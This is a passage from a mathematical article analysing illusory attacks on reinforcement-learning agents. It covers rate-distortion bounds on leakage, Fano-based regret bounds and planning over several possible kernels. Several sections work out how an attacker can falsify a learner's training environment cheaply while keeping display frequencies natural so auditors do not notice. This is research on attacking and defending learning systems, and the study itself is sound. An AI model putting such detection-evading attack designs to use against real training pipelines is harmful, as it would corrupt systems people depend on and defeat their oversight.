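3. Compute the display frequencies that this channel produces, Q(y) = Σₓ p(x)P(y|x).
4. Go back to step 2 with the new Q, and stop when the numbers settle.

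Each update lowers the quantity being minimised or leaves it unchanged. Blahut and Arimoto published the method independently in 1972, and Csiszár later proved that it converges. The starting guess must give nonzero probability to every display that the best channel uses, because each update only multiplies the current probabilities, so a display that starts at zero stays at zero.

*Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources* (2017) adds a stopping rule that bounds the error. If no display's log-probability rose by more than δ in the last round, the estimate of the curve is within δ of the true value. In the basic algorithm, the user picks λ and finds out afterwards which budget it corresponds to. *A Constrained BA Algorithm for Rate-Distortion and Distortion-Rate Functions* (2023) solves for λ within each round, so the user can set the budget directly.

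### Equally likely kernels

No algorithm is necessary when there are two equally likely kernels and each false display costs one unit. Let E be 1 if the display is false and 0 if it is true. Anyone who knows both Y and E knows X, so the uncertainty about X given Y equals the uncertainty about E given Y. Therefore

$$H(X\mid Y)=H(E\mid Y)\le H(E)\le h(B),$$

where h(B) is the entropy of a quantity with two values, whose probabilities are B and 1 − B. The last step holds for budgets up to one half, because E equals 1 with a probability of at most B. An attacker that shows the wrong kernel with probability B, whichever kernel is true, turns both inequalities into equalities. So

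$$L(B)=1-h(B)\qquad\text{for } 0\le B\le \tfrac12 .$$

| Budget | Lowest leakage | Bits removed per extra unit of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 bits | 6.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 bits | 4.2 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 bits | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 bits | 1.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.03 bits | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of B = 0.11, the attacker removes half a bit of information. Removing the full bit takes a total budget more than four times as large. The remaining half bit can still be very useful to the learner. At B = 0.11, a learner that trusts the display identifies the right kernel 89% of the time.

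If the kernels have unequal probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula becomes h(p) − h(B), which reaches zero when B equals the smaller probability. In the earlier example with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, this happens at a budget of 1/3, the amount needed to always show state 2.

For m equally likely kernels and a unit cost for any false display,

$$L(B)=\log_2 m-h(B)-B\log_2(m-1)\qquad\text{for } 0\le B\le 1-\tfrac1m .$$

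The best attack shows the true kernel with probability 1 − B and otherwise shows one of the others at random. With six kernels, there are 2.58 bits to hide, and a budget of 0.11 still reveals 1.83 of them, or 71%. The attacker needs a budget of about 0.225 to hide half the information and 5/6 to hide all of it. With more kernels, the attacker has to show a false one more often.

### The preprint's costs

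Lu and colleagues give an example in which the two false displays have different costs. The kernels are equally likely, showing X₂ when X₁ is true costs 1.5, and showing X₁ when X₂ is true costs 2. Honest displays are free. Let p₁ be the probability of a false display when X₁ is true and p₂ the probability when X₂ is true. The expected cost is then 0.75p₁ + p₂, and the leakage is

$$I(X;Y)=h\!\left(\frac{1+p_1-p_2}{2}\right)-\frac{h(p_1)+h(p_2)}{2}.$$

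This is a shorter form of the expression that Lu and colleagues print, and their expression is correct.

Leakage is zero when both rows are the same. The probability of showing X₂ is p₁ if X₁ is true and 1 − p₂ if X₂ is true, so zero leakage requires p₁ + p₂ = 1. The cost is then 1 − 0.25p₁, which reaches its minimum of 0.75 at p₁ = 1, where the attack always shows X₂. The 50/50 display that Lu and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper also leaks nothing, but it would cost 0.875 here.

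For a smaller budget, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best attack. With λ = 1 and equal starting frequencies, the frequency of X₂ displays rises from 0.5 to 0.531, 0.552 and 0.568 in the first three rounds and eventually settles at 0.607. The resulting channel has p₁ = 0.353 and p₂ = 0.139.

| Attack | p₁ | p₂ | Expected cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the true kernel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
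| Best channel for λ = 1 | 0.353 | 0.139 | 0.40 | 0.21 bits |
| Always X₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Either kernel, by a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Always X₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the other kernel | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 bit |

A little over half of the 0.75 removes almost four fifths of the information.

If both costs were one unit, the coin and the two constant decoys would all cost exactly 0.5, and there would be no reason to prefer any of them on grounds of cost. Unequal costs break the tie in favour of a decoy. The curve also ends differently. With equal costs it flattens out as it approaches zero, but here it still falls by about 0.24 bits per unit of budget just before it reaches zero at 0.75. (Regret peaks at slightly smaller budgets, 0.711 and 0.7285, in two of the experiments by Lu and colleagues.)

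### Can a victim reverse a fixed attack?

Lu and colleagues' case for random attacks is that a victim can reverse a fixed one. In the two-state environment, this was true of a swap but not of a constant decoy. Leakage gives the general rule. If a fixed rule f turns X into Y = f(X), the display contains no randomness of its own, so the leakage is exactly the entropy of the display:

$$I(X;f(X))=H(f(X)).$$

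A one-to-one rule reveals all of H(X), a constant decoy reveals nothing, and a rule that merges only some kernels reveals an amount in between.

A constant decoy would also work in the air-defence example, where the observer sends probing drones and the defender shows them a working system with probability one half, borrowing one if it has none. The defender could instead leave air defence off during every probe. The observer would learn just as little, and the defender would never have to borrow a system.

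Randomness becomes necessary when the budget is too small for a decoy. Under the preprint's costs, every fixed rule that costs less than 0.75 leaks the full bit, while the best random display leaks only 0.21 bits at a cost of 0.40. With more kernels, fixed rules can reach some intermediate levels of leakage, but inefficiently. For six equally likely kernels and unit costs, the best fixed rule shows one decoy for some of the kernels and the truth for the rest.

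| Expected cost | Leakage of the best fixed rule | Leakage of the best random display |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 1/6 | 2.25 bits | 1.55 bits |
| 1/3 | 1.79 bits | 0.89 bits |
| 1/2 | 1.25 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 2/3 | 0.65 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

Even this advantage shrinks for an attacker that controls many training runs, each with its own true kernel. Krishnamachari's code for two coin tosses also works as a fixed attack on two runs. The attacker shows the true kernel in the first run and repeats it in the second, whatever the second run's true kernel is. This costs 0.25 and leaks half a bit per run. No fixed rule for a single run with two equally likely kernels can leak half a bit. By Shannon's theorem, fixed rules for longer batches can bring the leakage per run as close to L(B) as the attacker likes, and the gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root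 of the number of runs.

### Keeping the frequencies natural

An attacker may also randomise the display so that an outside observer sees each kernel as often as usual. The solution to the minimisation problem often changes these frequencies. In the example with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the best attack with a budget of 0.2 shows state 1 only 22% of the time instead of 33%. As the budget grows, the best attack shows state 1 less often, and at a budget of 1/3 it never shows it.

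Compression has a similar problem. At low bit rates, the reproduction with the least distortion tends to be a blurry average that looks unlike any real picture. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, therefore add a limit on how much the distribution of reproductions may differ from that of the originals, and call the result the rate-distortion-perception function. In the notation for attacks, it is

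$$L(B,\tau)=\min_{P(Y\mid X)} I(X;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,C(X\to Y)\le B,\quad d(p_X,p_Y)\le\tau,$$

where d measures the difference between the prior and the display frequencies. It can be a KL divergence, in which case τ is a cap on detectability for the outside observer. Blau and Michaeli do not discuss attacks, and Lu and colleagues do not put any limit on display frequencies, so neither paper makes this connection.

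Blau and Michaeli prove that the function never rises when either limit loosens, and that it is convex under a mild condition on d. They also solve it for a source with two values, unit costs and total variation as the measure of difference. If the rarer value has probability p, zero leakage becomes possible at a budget of

$$2p(1-p)-(1-2p)\,\tau\qquad\text{for }\tau\le p .$$

For p = 1/3 and exact frequencies, this gives the same 0.44 as in the earlier comparison of displays, where the constant decoy required 0.33. The difference is smaller for smaller budgets. With a budget of 0.2 units, the attacker leaks 0.196 bits without the frequency limit and 0.218 bits with exact frequencies.

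Keeping the natural frequencies adds to an attack's cost only in some cases. Blau and Michaeli show that it raises the curve somewhere if the average distortion of reproducing everything as a fixed value z depends on z. For an attacker, that distortion is the average cost of the constant decoy z. With two equally likely kernels and unit costs, both decoys cost 0.5, and the best attack keeps the natural frequencies at every budget. Under the preprint's costs, the decoys cost 0.75 and 1, so looking natural adds to the attacker's cost. To keep the frequencies natural, the attacker must use the same probability of a false display for both kernels, and leakage reaches zero only when that probability is one half. This 50/50 display has the lowest cost of any attack that leaks nothing and keeps the frequencies natural. It costs 0.875, which is 0.125 more than the 0.75 decoy.

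Blau and Michaeli prove that, for squared-error distortion, keeping the natural frequencies at most doubles the distortion at a given rate. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) describes how to achieve this by drawing a fresh sample from the posterior instead of showing the usual reproduction. An attacker first draws Y from the best ordinary channel, then draws a kernel X′ from P(X|Y) and shows X′. The frequencies of X′ match the prior, and X′ can't leak more than Y did. If the cost function is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality (a change made in two steps never costs less than the direct change), the average cost of X′ is at most twice that of Y.

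Fixing the display frequencies also changes how one computes the best channel. Chen and Khisti explain that the problem becomes entropic optimal transport, whose standard solution method is the Sinkhorn algorithm. The algorithm starts from the table of weights 2^(−λC) and rescales the rows and columns in turn until the row totals match the prior and the column totals match the required frequencies.

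Chen and Khisti also distinguish between matching the distribution of each symbol and matching that of the whole sequence. This distinction matters for an attacker that handles runs in batches. In the two-run attack, each display shows X₁ half the time, as it should. But the two displays always agree, and honest displays would agree only half the time, so an auditor who compares consecutive runs would soon notice.

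### What the attacker has to know

In the model of Lu and colleagues, the attacker knows the true kernel before it chooses a display, but many attacks do not need this knowledge. If leakage is zero, the display is independent of X, so an attacker that can install any kernel never has to observe the true one. An attacker using a constant decoy needs the prior only to work out which decoy uses the least of its budget.

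With two kernels, the attacker does not need to know X, whatever the budget. For example, under the preprint's costs with λ = 1, the attacker can exactly reproduce the best channel's display probabilities by installing X₂ with probability 0.353, installing X₁ with probability 0.139, and otherwise leaving the environment alone. This method has the same cost as the best channel only if installing a kernel that is already in place costs nothing. If every installation counts toward the cost, the cost doubles from 0.40 to 0.81, because half of the installations change nothing.

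With three or more kernels, this trick may no longer give the best channel, because it shows a given false kernel with the same probability whichever other kernel is true. The best channel generally makes this probability depend on the true kernel, since some disguises use more of the budget than others. An attacker with an intermediate budget may therefore need to know X, even though an attacker whose budget allows zero leakage does not.

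Lu and colleagues consider an attacker that can only relabel states, in an environment with three states and six equally likely kernels, which are all relabellings of one another. The attacker picks one of the six permutations of the states at random and applies it throughout training, so the agent is equally likely to see any of the six kernels, whatever the true one is. They point out that this attacker doesn't need to know the kernel's values. To show a constant decoy, however, it would need to know which permutation turns the true kernel into the decoy.

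Every relabelling preserves some features, such as whether an action's outcome is certain or random, so some information will leak if the prior includes kernels that differ in them. The rewards can leak information too. In the corrupted records that Lu and colleagues describe, the attacker changes the states but not the rewards. In their three-state example, rewards lie between 1.0 and 1.3 in state 0, between 2.0 and 2.3 in state 1, and between 3.0 and 3.3 in state 2. An agent that knows the reward table could read the true state from each reward and undo the permutation.

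## From missing information to a lower bound on regret

Low leakage doesn't by itself reduce the learner's reward. To show that missing information leads to lost reward, Lu and colleagues make two assumptions about the environment in their Theorem 3.1.

The first is that every possible kernel X has its own optimal policy π*(X), which is not optimal for any other kernel. The second is that, for some number ε greater than zero, every other policy loses more than ε under X from at least one starting state:

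$$\max_s\big[V_X^{\pi^*(X)}(s)-V_X^{\pi}(s)\big]>\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all }\pi\neq\pi^*(X).$$

Now imagine a guesser that sees the shown kernel Y, knows the prior and the attack channel, and names the most probable true kernel. Let P_e be the probability that it is wrong. The theorem states that

$$\text{regret}\;\ge\;\varepsilon P_e .$$

### The proof

The proof treats the learner as if it were a guesser.

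1. Suppose the learner has trained under Y and settled on a policy. If this policy is optimal for one of the possible kernels, take that kernel as the learner's guess at X. By the first assumption, there is only one such kernel. If the policy is optimal for none of them, take any kernel as the guess.
2. If the learner had chosen π*(X), the guess would have been X. So whenever the guess is wrong, the policy is also wrong.
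3. By the second assumption, a wrong policy loses more than ε. The average regret is therefore at least ε times the probability that the guess is wrong.
4. The guess depends on X only through Y, so it is wrong at least as often as the best guess from Y, which is wrong with probability P_e.

The argument is correct. Lu and colleagues specify a particular guess for the case where the policy is optimal for no kernel, but any guess works, because such a policy is suboptimal whichever kernel is the true one. The proof also doesn't require the learner to know the attack channel or to minimise its regret. The bound therefore holds for a trusting learner too, although that learner's regret may be far higher.

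Lu and colleagues assume that policies pick a single action in each state, and this assumption matters. An agent that could randomise its actions might follow π*(X) except for one action in a million. It would lose almost nothing, and no positive ε would satisfy the second assumption.

In the two-state environment with kernels X₁ and X₂, each kernel has only three wrong policies. Under X₁, taking action a in both states loses up to 7.21, taking b in both loses up to 8.1, and swapping the two correct actions loses 8.66. The figures for X₂ are the same with the actions exchanged. So ε can be anything below 7.21. If the kernels are equally likely and no information leaks, the best guesser is wrong half the time, and the theorem guarantees a regret of at least about 3.61. The informed learner loses 4.33. The bound is lower because it counts every mistake as a loss of 7.21, the smallest possible,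 while the informed learner's mistakes here lose 8.66 each.

### Three forms of Fano's inequality

The second part of the theorem derives P_e from the leakage, using an inequality that Robert Fano found in the early 1950s.

Suppose there are m possible kernels. Someone who has been given a guess at X needs to learn two more things to know X for certain. The first is whether the guess is wrong, which takes at most h(P_e) bits, where h is the entropy of a quantity with two values. If the guess is wrong, they also need to know which of the other m − 1 kernels is true. That takes at most log₂(m − 1) bits, and they need them only with probability P_e. So

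$$h(P_e)+P_e\log_2(m-1)\;\ge\;H(X\mid Y)=H(X)-I(X;Y).$$

If little information leaks, the right side is large, and P_e must be large as well.

Lu and colleagues print log₂ m in place of log₂(m − 1). This counts the guessed kernel among the candidates even after the guess has turned out to be wrong. Their inequality is still true, but it gives a lower figure for P_e. They then weaken it further by replacing h(P_e) with its largest possible value, 1:

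$$P_e\ge\frac{H(X\mid Y)-1}{\log_2 m}.$$

The last form is easier to use because it can be solved for P_e by hand. The table compares the three forms when all kernels are equally likely and no information leaks.

| Possible kernels | True error | Fano with m − 1 | Fano as printed | Weakened form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

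The weakened form gives no positive lower bound on regret when the remaining uncertainty is one bit or less. This is always true with two kernels, as in most of the preprint's examples. The printed form would give a lower bound of 1.64 in the two-state environment, less than half of what the theorem gives with the true error.

The form with m − 1 needs nothing extra and is exact in more cases than the table shows. For equally likely kernels and a unit cost for every false display, the least leakage on a budget B was log₂ m − h(B) − B log₂(m − 1). This matches Fano's inequality with equality at P_e = B, so the best attack leaves the guesser with exactly the minimum error that the inequality allows.

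Anyone who knows the attack channel can skip Fano's inequality and compute the error directly. The best guesser picks the largest entry in each column of the joint table, so

$$P_e=1-\sum_y\max_x p(x,y).$$

Fano's inequality is useful when only the leakage is known, or for a statement about every attack with a given leakage.

### Near ties and shared policies

A good figure for P_e still leaves the problem of ε, which depends on the least harmful mistake that any policy could make.

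Suppose the agent in the two-state environment has a third action, c, which has the same effect as a but gives 0.01 less reward. Under X₁, an agent that uses c to leave state 0 and b to stay in state 1 loses only 0.01. So ε must be below 0.01, and the theorem's guarantee at zero leakage falls from 3.61 to 0.005. The informed learner never has a reason to use c and still loses 4.33.

Large environments usually contain near ties of this kind. Let Δ be the smallest gap in value, over all kernels and states, between the best and second-best actions if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The largest usable ε then lies between Δ and Δ/(1 − γ). The theorem's guarantee is close to zero unless every wrong action is clearly worse than the best one.

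The theorem no longer applies if some kernels share an optimal policy. For example, we can add a waiting state to the original two-state environment. An agent that starts there has only one action and earns nothing until the environment moves it to state 0, after which it can't return. The probability of this move at each step is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the kernel. Combining these four probabilities with the two versions of the original kernel gives eight equally likely kernels but only two optimal policies, because the agent has nothing to decide in the waiting state.

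A guesser with no information is wrong about the kernel with probability 7/8. Multiplying this by 7.21 would give a regret of 6.31, more than the informed learner's 4.33. The proof fails at its second step because the learner can be wrong about the waiting time and still have the right policy.

Guessing the optimal policy instead of the kernel fixes this. We group the kernels by their optimal policies and let G be the group that contains the true kernel. By the same four steps, regret is at least ε times the error of the best guess at G. Since G is a function of X, the display carries no more information about G than about X, so the remaining uncertainty about G is at least H(G) − I(X;Y). In the example, H(G) is 1 bit instead of 3, the error at zero leakage is one half, and the guarantee is 3.61 again.

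### Regret as the distortion

Both problems disappear if the bound accounts for the size of each mistake. One way to do this is to apply rate-distortion theory to the learner's problem, with regret as the distortion. Lu and colleagues instead apply the theory to the attacker's problem, with the cost of a false display as the distortion.

Let d(x,π) be the largest loss, over starting states, from following policy π when the true kernel is x. The distortion-rate function is the smallest average loss that is possible when the policy may depend on the true kernel through at most R bits:

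$$D(R)=\min_{P(\pi\mid x)\,:\;I(X;\Pi)\le R}\;\mathbb{E}\,d(X,\Pi).$$

Π is the policy, treated as a random quantity. D(R) is the inverse of the rate-distortion function, which fixes the loss and minimises the bits. For every learner and every attack,

$$\text{regret}\;\ge\;D\big(I(X;Y)\big).$$

The learner computes its policy Π from Y, possibly with some random choices of its own, so I(X;Π) is at most I(X;Y) by the data-processing inequality. The learner's conditional distribution P(π|x) is therefore one of those over which D takes the minimum, and its average loss can't be below that minimum.

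This proof doesn't assume different optimal policies or a gap ε. It also works for agents that randomise their actions, as long as the minimum includes randomised policies.

At zero leakage the bound is exact. If R is zero, the policy must be independent of the true kernel. The average loss is then a weighted average of the losses of fixed policies, and the smallest possible value is

$$D(0)=\min_\pi\sum_x p(x)\,d(x,\pi).$$

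An informed learner that sees an uninformative display picks exactly this policy, so its regret equals D(0) under every attack that leaks nothing.

In the two-state environment, D(R) = 8.66P, where P is the error probability of at most one half for which h(P) = 1 − R. The policies that use the same action in both states can be ignored, because a coin toss between the other two has a lower average loss under either kernel. Choosing the wrong one of those two always gives a loss of 8.66. The next table compares the bounds for an attacker that shows the wrong kernel with probability 0.5, 0.25, 0.11 or 0.

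| Leakage | Informed learner's regret | Distortion-rate bound | 7.21 × true error | Theorem with printed Fano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 3.61 | 1.64 |
| 0.19 bits | 2.17 | 2.17 | 1.80 | 1.19 |
| 0.50 bits | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distortion-rate bound is exact in every row, but only because this attack treats the two kernels alike. The unequal costs in the preprint led to a channel that leaks 0.21 bits at a cost of 0.40. The informed learner loses 2.13 against that attack, while the bound is 2.07.

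Substituting the least leakage L(B) into D gives a lower bound on regret for an attacker with budget B. With unit costs, this bound is D(L(B)) = 8.66B in this environment. Hiding the first half bit uses 0.11 units of budget and forces a regret of 0.95. Hiding the second half bit uses another 0.39 units and adds 3.38. The bits that take the least budget to hide also add the least regret, and here the two effects cancel exactly, so every unit of budget adds the same amount of regret.

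The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can also compute D(R), with losses in place of the attacker's costs. *An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) extends this kind of alternating calculation to other measures of leakage. The table of losses can be very large because it needs a column for every policy. An environment with 12 states and 4 actions in each has almost 17 million deterministic policies. For large environments, a bound with a crude ε may be the only one practical to compute.

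### Stratonovich's value of information

Ruslan Stratonovich worked out the general form of this bound in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, long before anyone applied it to attacks on learning systems. Stratonovich (2020), in *Theory of Information and its Value*, the English version of a book from 1975, sets out the resulting theory. Its central quantity is the greatest reduction in expected loss that a given amount of information can bring. In the notation used here, it is

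$$V(R)=D(0)-D(R).$$

Kamatsuka, Yoshida and Matsushima (2022), in *A Generalization of the Stratonovich's Value of Information*, prove that a signal with at most R bits about X cannot reduce a decision-maker's expected loss by more than V(R). Their proof uses data processing as the argument above does, and it covers any decision whose loss depends on the truth and the action, including the choice of a policy. V(0) is zero, and V never falls as R grows. When leakage is measured by mutual information, V is also concave, so the first bits can be worth the most. In the two-state environment, the first half bit is worth 3.38 to the learner and the second only 0.95.

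Kamatsuka and colleagues also show when a signal reaches the limit. The sender finds the channel from truths to actions that has the smallest expected loss for R bits, then draws an action from it and sends that action as the signal. Stratonovich's original proof used a longer signal, the full posterior distribution. Kamatsuka and colleagues apply their method to privacy, where a data holder uses it to help a legitimate user as much as possible while limiting what a spy can learn.

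D(I(X;Y)) is the learner's loss when every leaked bit helps it choose a better policy, which is the most favourable case for the learner. No attacker would choose a signal that does this. An attack that leaks the same number of less useful bits causes more regret than the bound guarantees.

*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) explains that Stratonovich also defined two versions of the value of information for signals without randomness. One requires the signal to be a function of the truth and limits its entropy, and the other limits the number of different signals. The version based on mutual information allows random signals and gives the highest value for a given number of bits, much as random displays gave the attacker the lowest leakage for its budget.

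More recent machine learning research has reached the same kind of bound from a different starting point. *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and colleagues, 2021) studies how much more a learner loses with its data than it would if it could see the unknown parameter. This excess loss is the informed learner's regret, with honest data in place of a shown kernel. The paper too treats it as a constrained rate-distortion problem. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy, 2021) uses a rate-distortion function to bound the regret of the best possible predictor from above and below.

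### Learners that choose what to learn

Most researchers who combine rate-distortion theory with regret study learners that face no attacker and could find out everything, but would do better to stop early.

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, describe an agent choosing among very many actions, each with a fixed reward between 0 and 1 that the agent discovers by trying it. With a million actions, identifying the best one takes about 20 bits of information and probably hundreds of thousands of attempts. Finding the first action with a reward of at least 0.9 takes about 4.7 bits and, on average, ten attempts. An agent that cares about near-term reward should settle for the second goal.

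They make this precise with a rate-distortion function whose distortion is regret. R(D) is the number of bits about the environment that an agent needs in order to choose actions that fall short of the best one by at most D on average. They prove that some strategy has a total discounted regret of at most

$$\frac{D}{1-\gamma}+\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma\,R(D)}{1-\gamma^2}} .$$

The first term is the reward lost by always taking an action that is D below the best. The second is the reward lost while learning which action that is. Γ, the information ratio, limits the squared loss of reward per unit of information the agent gains. If the average rewards come from a standard bandit with k actions and the agent sees only the reward of the action it takes, Γ is at most k/2. If the agent also sees what the other actions would have earned, Γ is at most 1/2, however many actions there are.

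Arumugam and Van Roy carried the approach over from single actions to whole environments. For an agent that learns a simplified MDP, one version of the result in the survey by Arumugam and colleagues bounds the regret over K episodes of H steps by

$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma K R}+2K(H+1)\sqrt{D(R)} .$$

Here R is the number of bits that the agent can acquire, and the distortion is again the squared gap in action values. The first term grows only with the square root of K, so its average per episode shrinks. The second term grows in proportion to K, because an agent that can never acquire more than R bits keeps making the same mistakes.

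These formulas resemble D(I(X;Y)), the bound for attacked learners, but they are upper bounds on a good learner's regret, while D(I(X;Y)) is a lower bound on any learner's regret. In the bound by Russo and Van Roy, a target that requires more bits increases the regret from learning, because the agent sacrifices reward to explore. By contrast, an attacked learner is judged only on its performance after training, so it loses nothing by gathering the bits in Y, and more bits can only help it.

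The learner also loses control over which bits it gets. Russo and Van Roy illustrate their function with a command centre that receives reports from an outpost near the fighting. The outpost sends only what matters for the orders, so a few bits may be enough, but in the attack model the enemy writes the reports. An honest environment would reveal whatever the agent explores for long enough, but a shown kernel need not.

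*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) simulates an agent that weighs reward against a penalty on each unit of information it uses. The agent chooses among three actions with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. When the penalty is small, the agent explores widely. When it is moderate, the agent concentrates on the action with the highest expected reward, and when it is very large, the agent chooses all three equally often. The last result cannot be optimal, because an agent that uses no information should always take the action with an expected reward of 1, just as a learner with zero leakage should use the best policy under the prior. The paper's algorithm starts from equal frequencies and changes them very little per round when the penalty is large, so it probably stopped before it reached the optimum.

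### Least leakage and greatest regret

Lu and colleagues write that the attacker's goal is to maximise regret, but the attack they propose minimises leakage. These aims differ because the value of information depends on the decision it informs.

If the same policy is best after every possible display, the learner would have done equally well without looking, however many bits the display carries. The perfect illusory attack by Franzmeyer and colleagues leaked a quarter of a bit, and whether that information has value depends on the task. It doesn't help an observer who only has to name the state, since always naming state 2 is right two thirds of the time and no use of the display does better. It did raise an informed observer's reward in the original task, where the right action is rewarded more in state 1.

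Arimoto's mutual information of infinite order, one of the measures Kamatsuka and colleagues list, compares the probability of a correct guess with and without the display. For the first observer, it is zero. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it can be zero even when X and Y are not independent.

The environment with the waiting state shows how much the two aims can differ. Suppose a false display costs 1.5 if it misrepresents what actions a and b do, 1 if it misrepresents the waiting time, and 2.5 if it does both. The attacker's budget is 0.75, just enough to hide either feature completely with a constant decoy.

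| Attack | Leakage | Informed learner's regret | Distortion-rate bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides only the waiting time | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Least leakage for the budget | 0.56 bits | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Hides only what the actions do | 2 bits | 4.33 | 0 |

The attack that leaks the least information uses about two thirds of its budget on the waiting time, because that feature carries two bits and the other feature carries only one. Neither of the waiting-time bits affects the learner's reward. The most harmful attack hides the one bit that does and leaks the other two. The distortion-rate bound for this attack is zero, because two bits would be more than enough to choose the right policy if they carried the relevant information.

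Minimizing leakage and maximizing regret can require different attacks even when there are only two kernels and all the information is relevant. Under the preprint's costs, showing X₂ in place of X₁ costs less than the reverse. In the two-state environment, the attack with the least leakage at a cost of 0.40 uses both kinds of false display and causes a regret of 2.13. Using only the less costly kind at the same total cost raises the leakage from 0.21 to 0.28 bits, but it also raises the regret to 2.33. Regret depends on how often the learner chooses wrongly, while leakage also depends on how confident the learner is when it chooses.

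With a budget large enough for zero leakage, the attacker achieves both aims at once. An informed learner can always ignore the display, so no attack can raise its regret above D(0), and an attack that leaks nothing raises it to exactly D(0). This holds for every reward function, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the learner cares about. To design the most harmful attack on a smaller budget, the attacker does need to know the rewards, because they determine which bits are worth hiding.

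## Acting without knowing which environment is real

An informed learner finishes training with a posterior over the possible kernels and must then turn it into a policy. This is routine when the kernel is known, because a single policy is best from every starting state. Lu and colleagues show that such a policy may not exist when there are even two possible kernels.

The counterexample is a two-state environment with two possible transition kernels, X₁ and X₂. Under X₁, action a moves the agent to the other state and action b keeps it in place, and under X₂ these effects are swapped. The two kernels are equally likely, as they are for a learner facing an attack that leaks no information.

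Two of the four possible policies take different actions in the two states, so each is right for only one of the two kernels. Their average value is again 4.65 from state 0 and 5.17 from state 1.

The other two policies use the same action in both states, so the agent either never moves or moves at every step. If it never moves, it earns 0.6 from state 0 and 9.5 from state 1. If it always moves, its values satisfy

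$$V(0)=0.15+0.9\,V(1),\qquad V(1)=0.3+0.9\,V(0),$$

which gives 2.21 from state 0 and 2.29 from state 1. The averages are (0.6 + 2.21)/2 = 1.41 and (9.5 + 2.29)/2 = 5.89.

An agent that starts in state 0 should therefore use different actions in different states (4.65 against 1.41), while one that starts in state 1 should use the same action in every state (5.89 against 5.17). The agent that starts in state 1 is already in the better state, and using the same action everywhere ensures that if it leaves, it comes straight back. Half the time, that policy would keep an agent that starts in state 0 there forever.

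Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. The best randomised policy from state 0 always takes one action in state 1 and takes the other action 63% of the time in state 0. It is worth about 4.85, but from state 1 the same-action policies remain best. (Lu and colleagues print the optimum for state 0 as always a in state 0 and a 37% of the time in state 1. That policy is worth only 2.94, so they seem to have swapped the two numbers.)

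### What restores an optimum

The difficulty comes from requiring one policy to be best from both starting states. If we fix how often the agent starts in each state, there is a single average to maximise, so a best policy exists. In this example, the different-action policies are best unless the agent starts in state 1 more than about 82% of the time.

Lu and colleagues' regret is also a single number, because it takes the largest loss over starting states and then averages over kernels. By that measure, the different-action policies lose 4.33 and the same-action policies lose 7.66. The informed learner therefore always has a best policy in the sense the regret bound requires, so the counterexample doesn't affect Theorem 3.1.

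A little memory also helps, because an agent that remembers where it started can use whichever policy is best from there. In this environment, the agent only needs to know the time step. Consider a policy that takes a if the agent is in state 0 at the first step, and b otherwise. From state 1 this is a same-action policy, worth 5.89. From state 0 it earns 8.7 under X₁. Under X₂ it wastes one step and then alternates between the states, earning 0.06 + 0.9 × 2.21 = 2.05. The average from state 0 is 5.37, and no policy that depends only on the state and the time does better from either state.

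### Planning for several kernels at once

Operations researchers call this kind of problem a multi-model MDP. *Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, 2021) introduced it for planners whose data sources disagree. The planner gives each model a weight and looks for the one policy with the highest weighted average reward. The paper's case study is treatment for blood pressure and cholesterol, where published models of cardiovascular risk conflict.

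If the weights are the posterior probabilities P(X|Y), this is nearly the informed learner's task. In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, Su and Petrik (2024) include a distribution of starting states in the definition, so an optimum always exists. They also note that maximising average reward is equivalent to minimising average regret. This equivalence fails under Lu and colleagues' definition of regret, because the starting state with the largest loss can differ between kernels.

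Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. Lu and colleagues also give a counterexample to their own planning algorithm. A real learner may therefore lose more than the ideal informed learner, even if it knows the posterior exactly.

Planning as if the average of the kernels were the true kernel fails completely in the two-state environment. Under the average of X₁ and X₂, either action moves the agent half the time, so every policy appears to be worth 3.39 from state 0, whether its real average is 4.65 or 1.41. Averaging treats the kernel as if it were redrawn at random at every step, when it actually stays fixed. Steimle (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, finds that planning with the average can be nearly optimal when the models are similar and tends to lose more value when they differ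 widely.

Su and Petrik identify a subtler mistake in an earlier algorithm, which keeps the initial weights at every step even though the agent's current state is evidence about the kernel. In the example with the clock, an agent that starts in state 0 and takes a will be in state 1 at the next step only if X₁ is true. Su and Petrik's algorithm reweights each model by the probability, under that model, of the agent being in that state at that time. They prove that it never does worse than the earlier algorithm, although it may stop at a policy that small changes cannot improve but larger ones might. Their problems end after a fixed number of steps. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021), in *Policy Based Branch and Bound*, study the version without an end, which is closer to the two-state example.

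### Planning for the worst kernel

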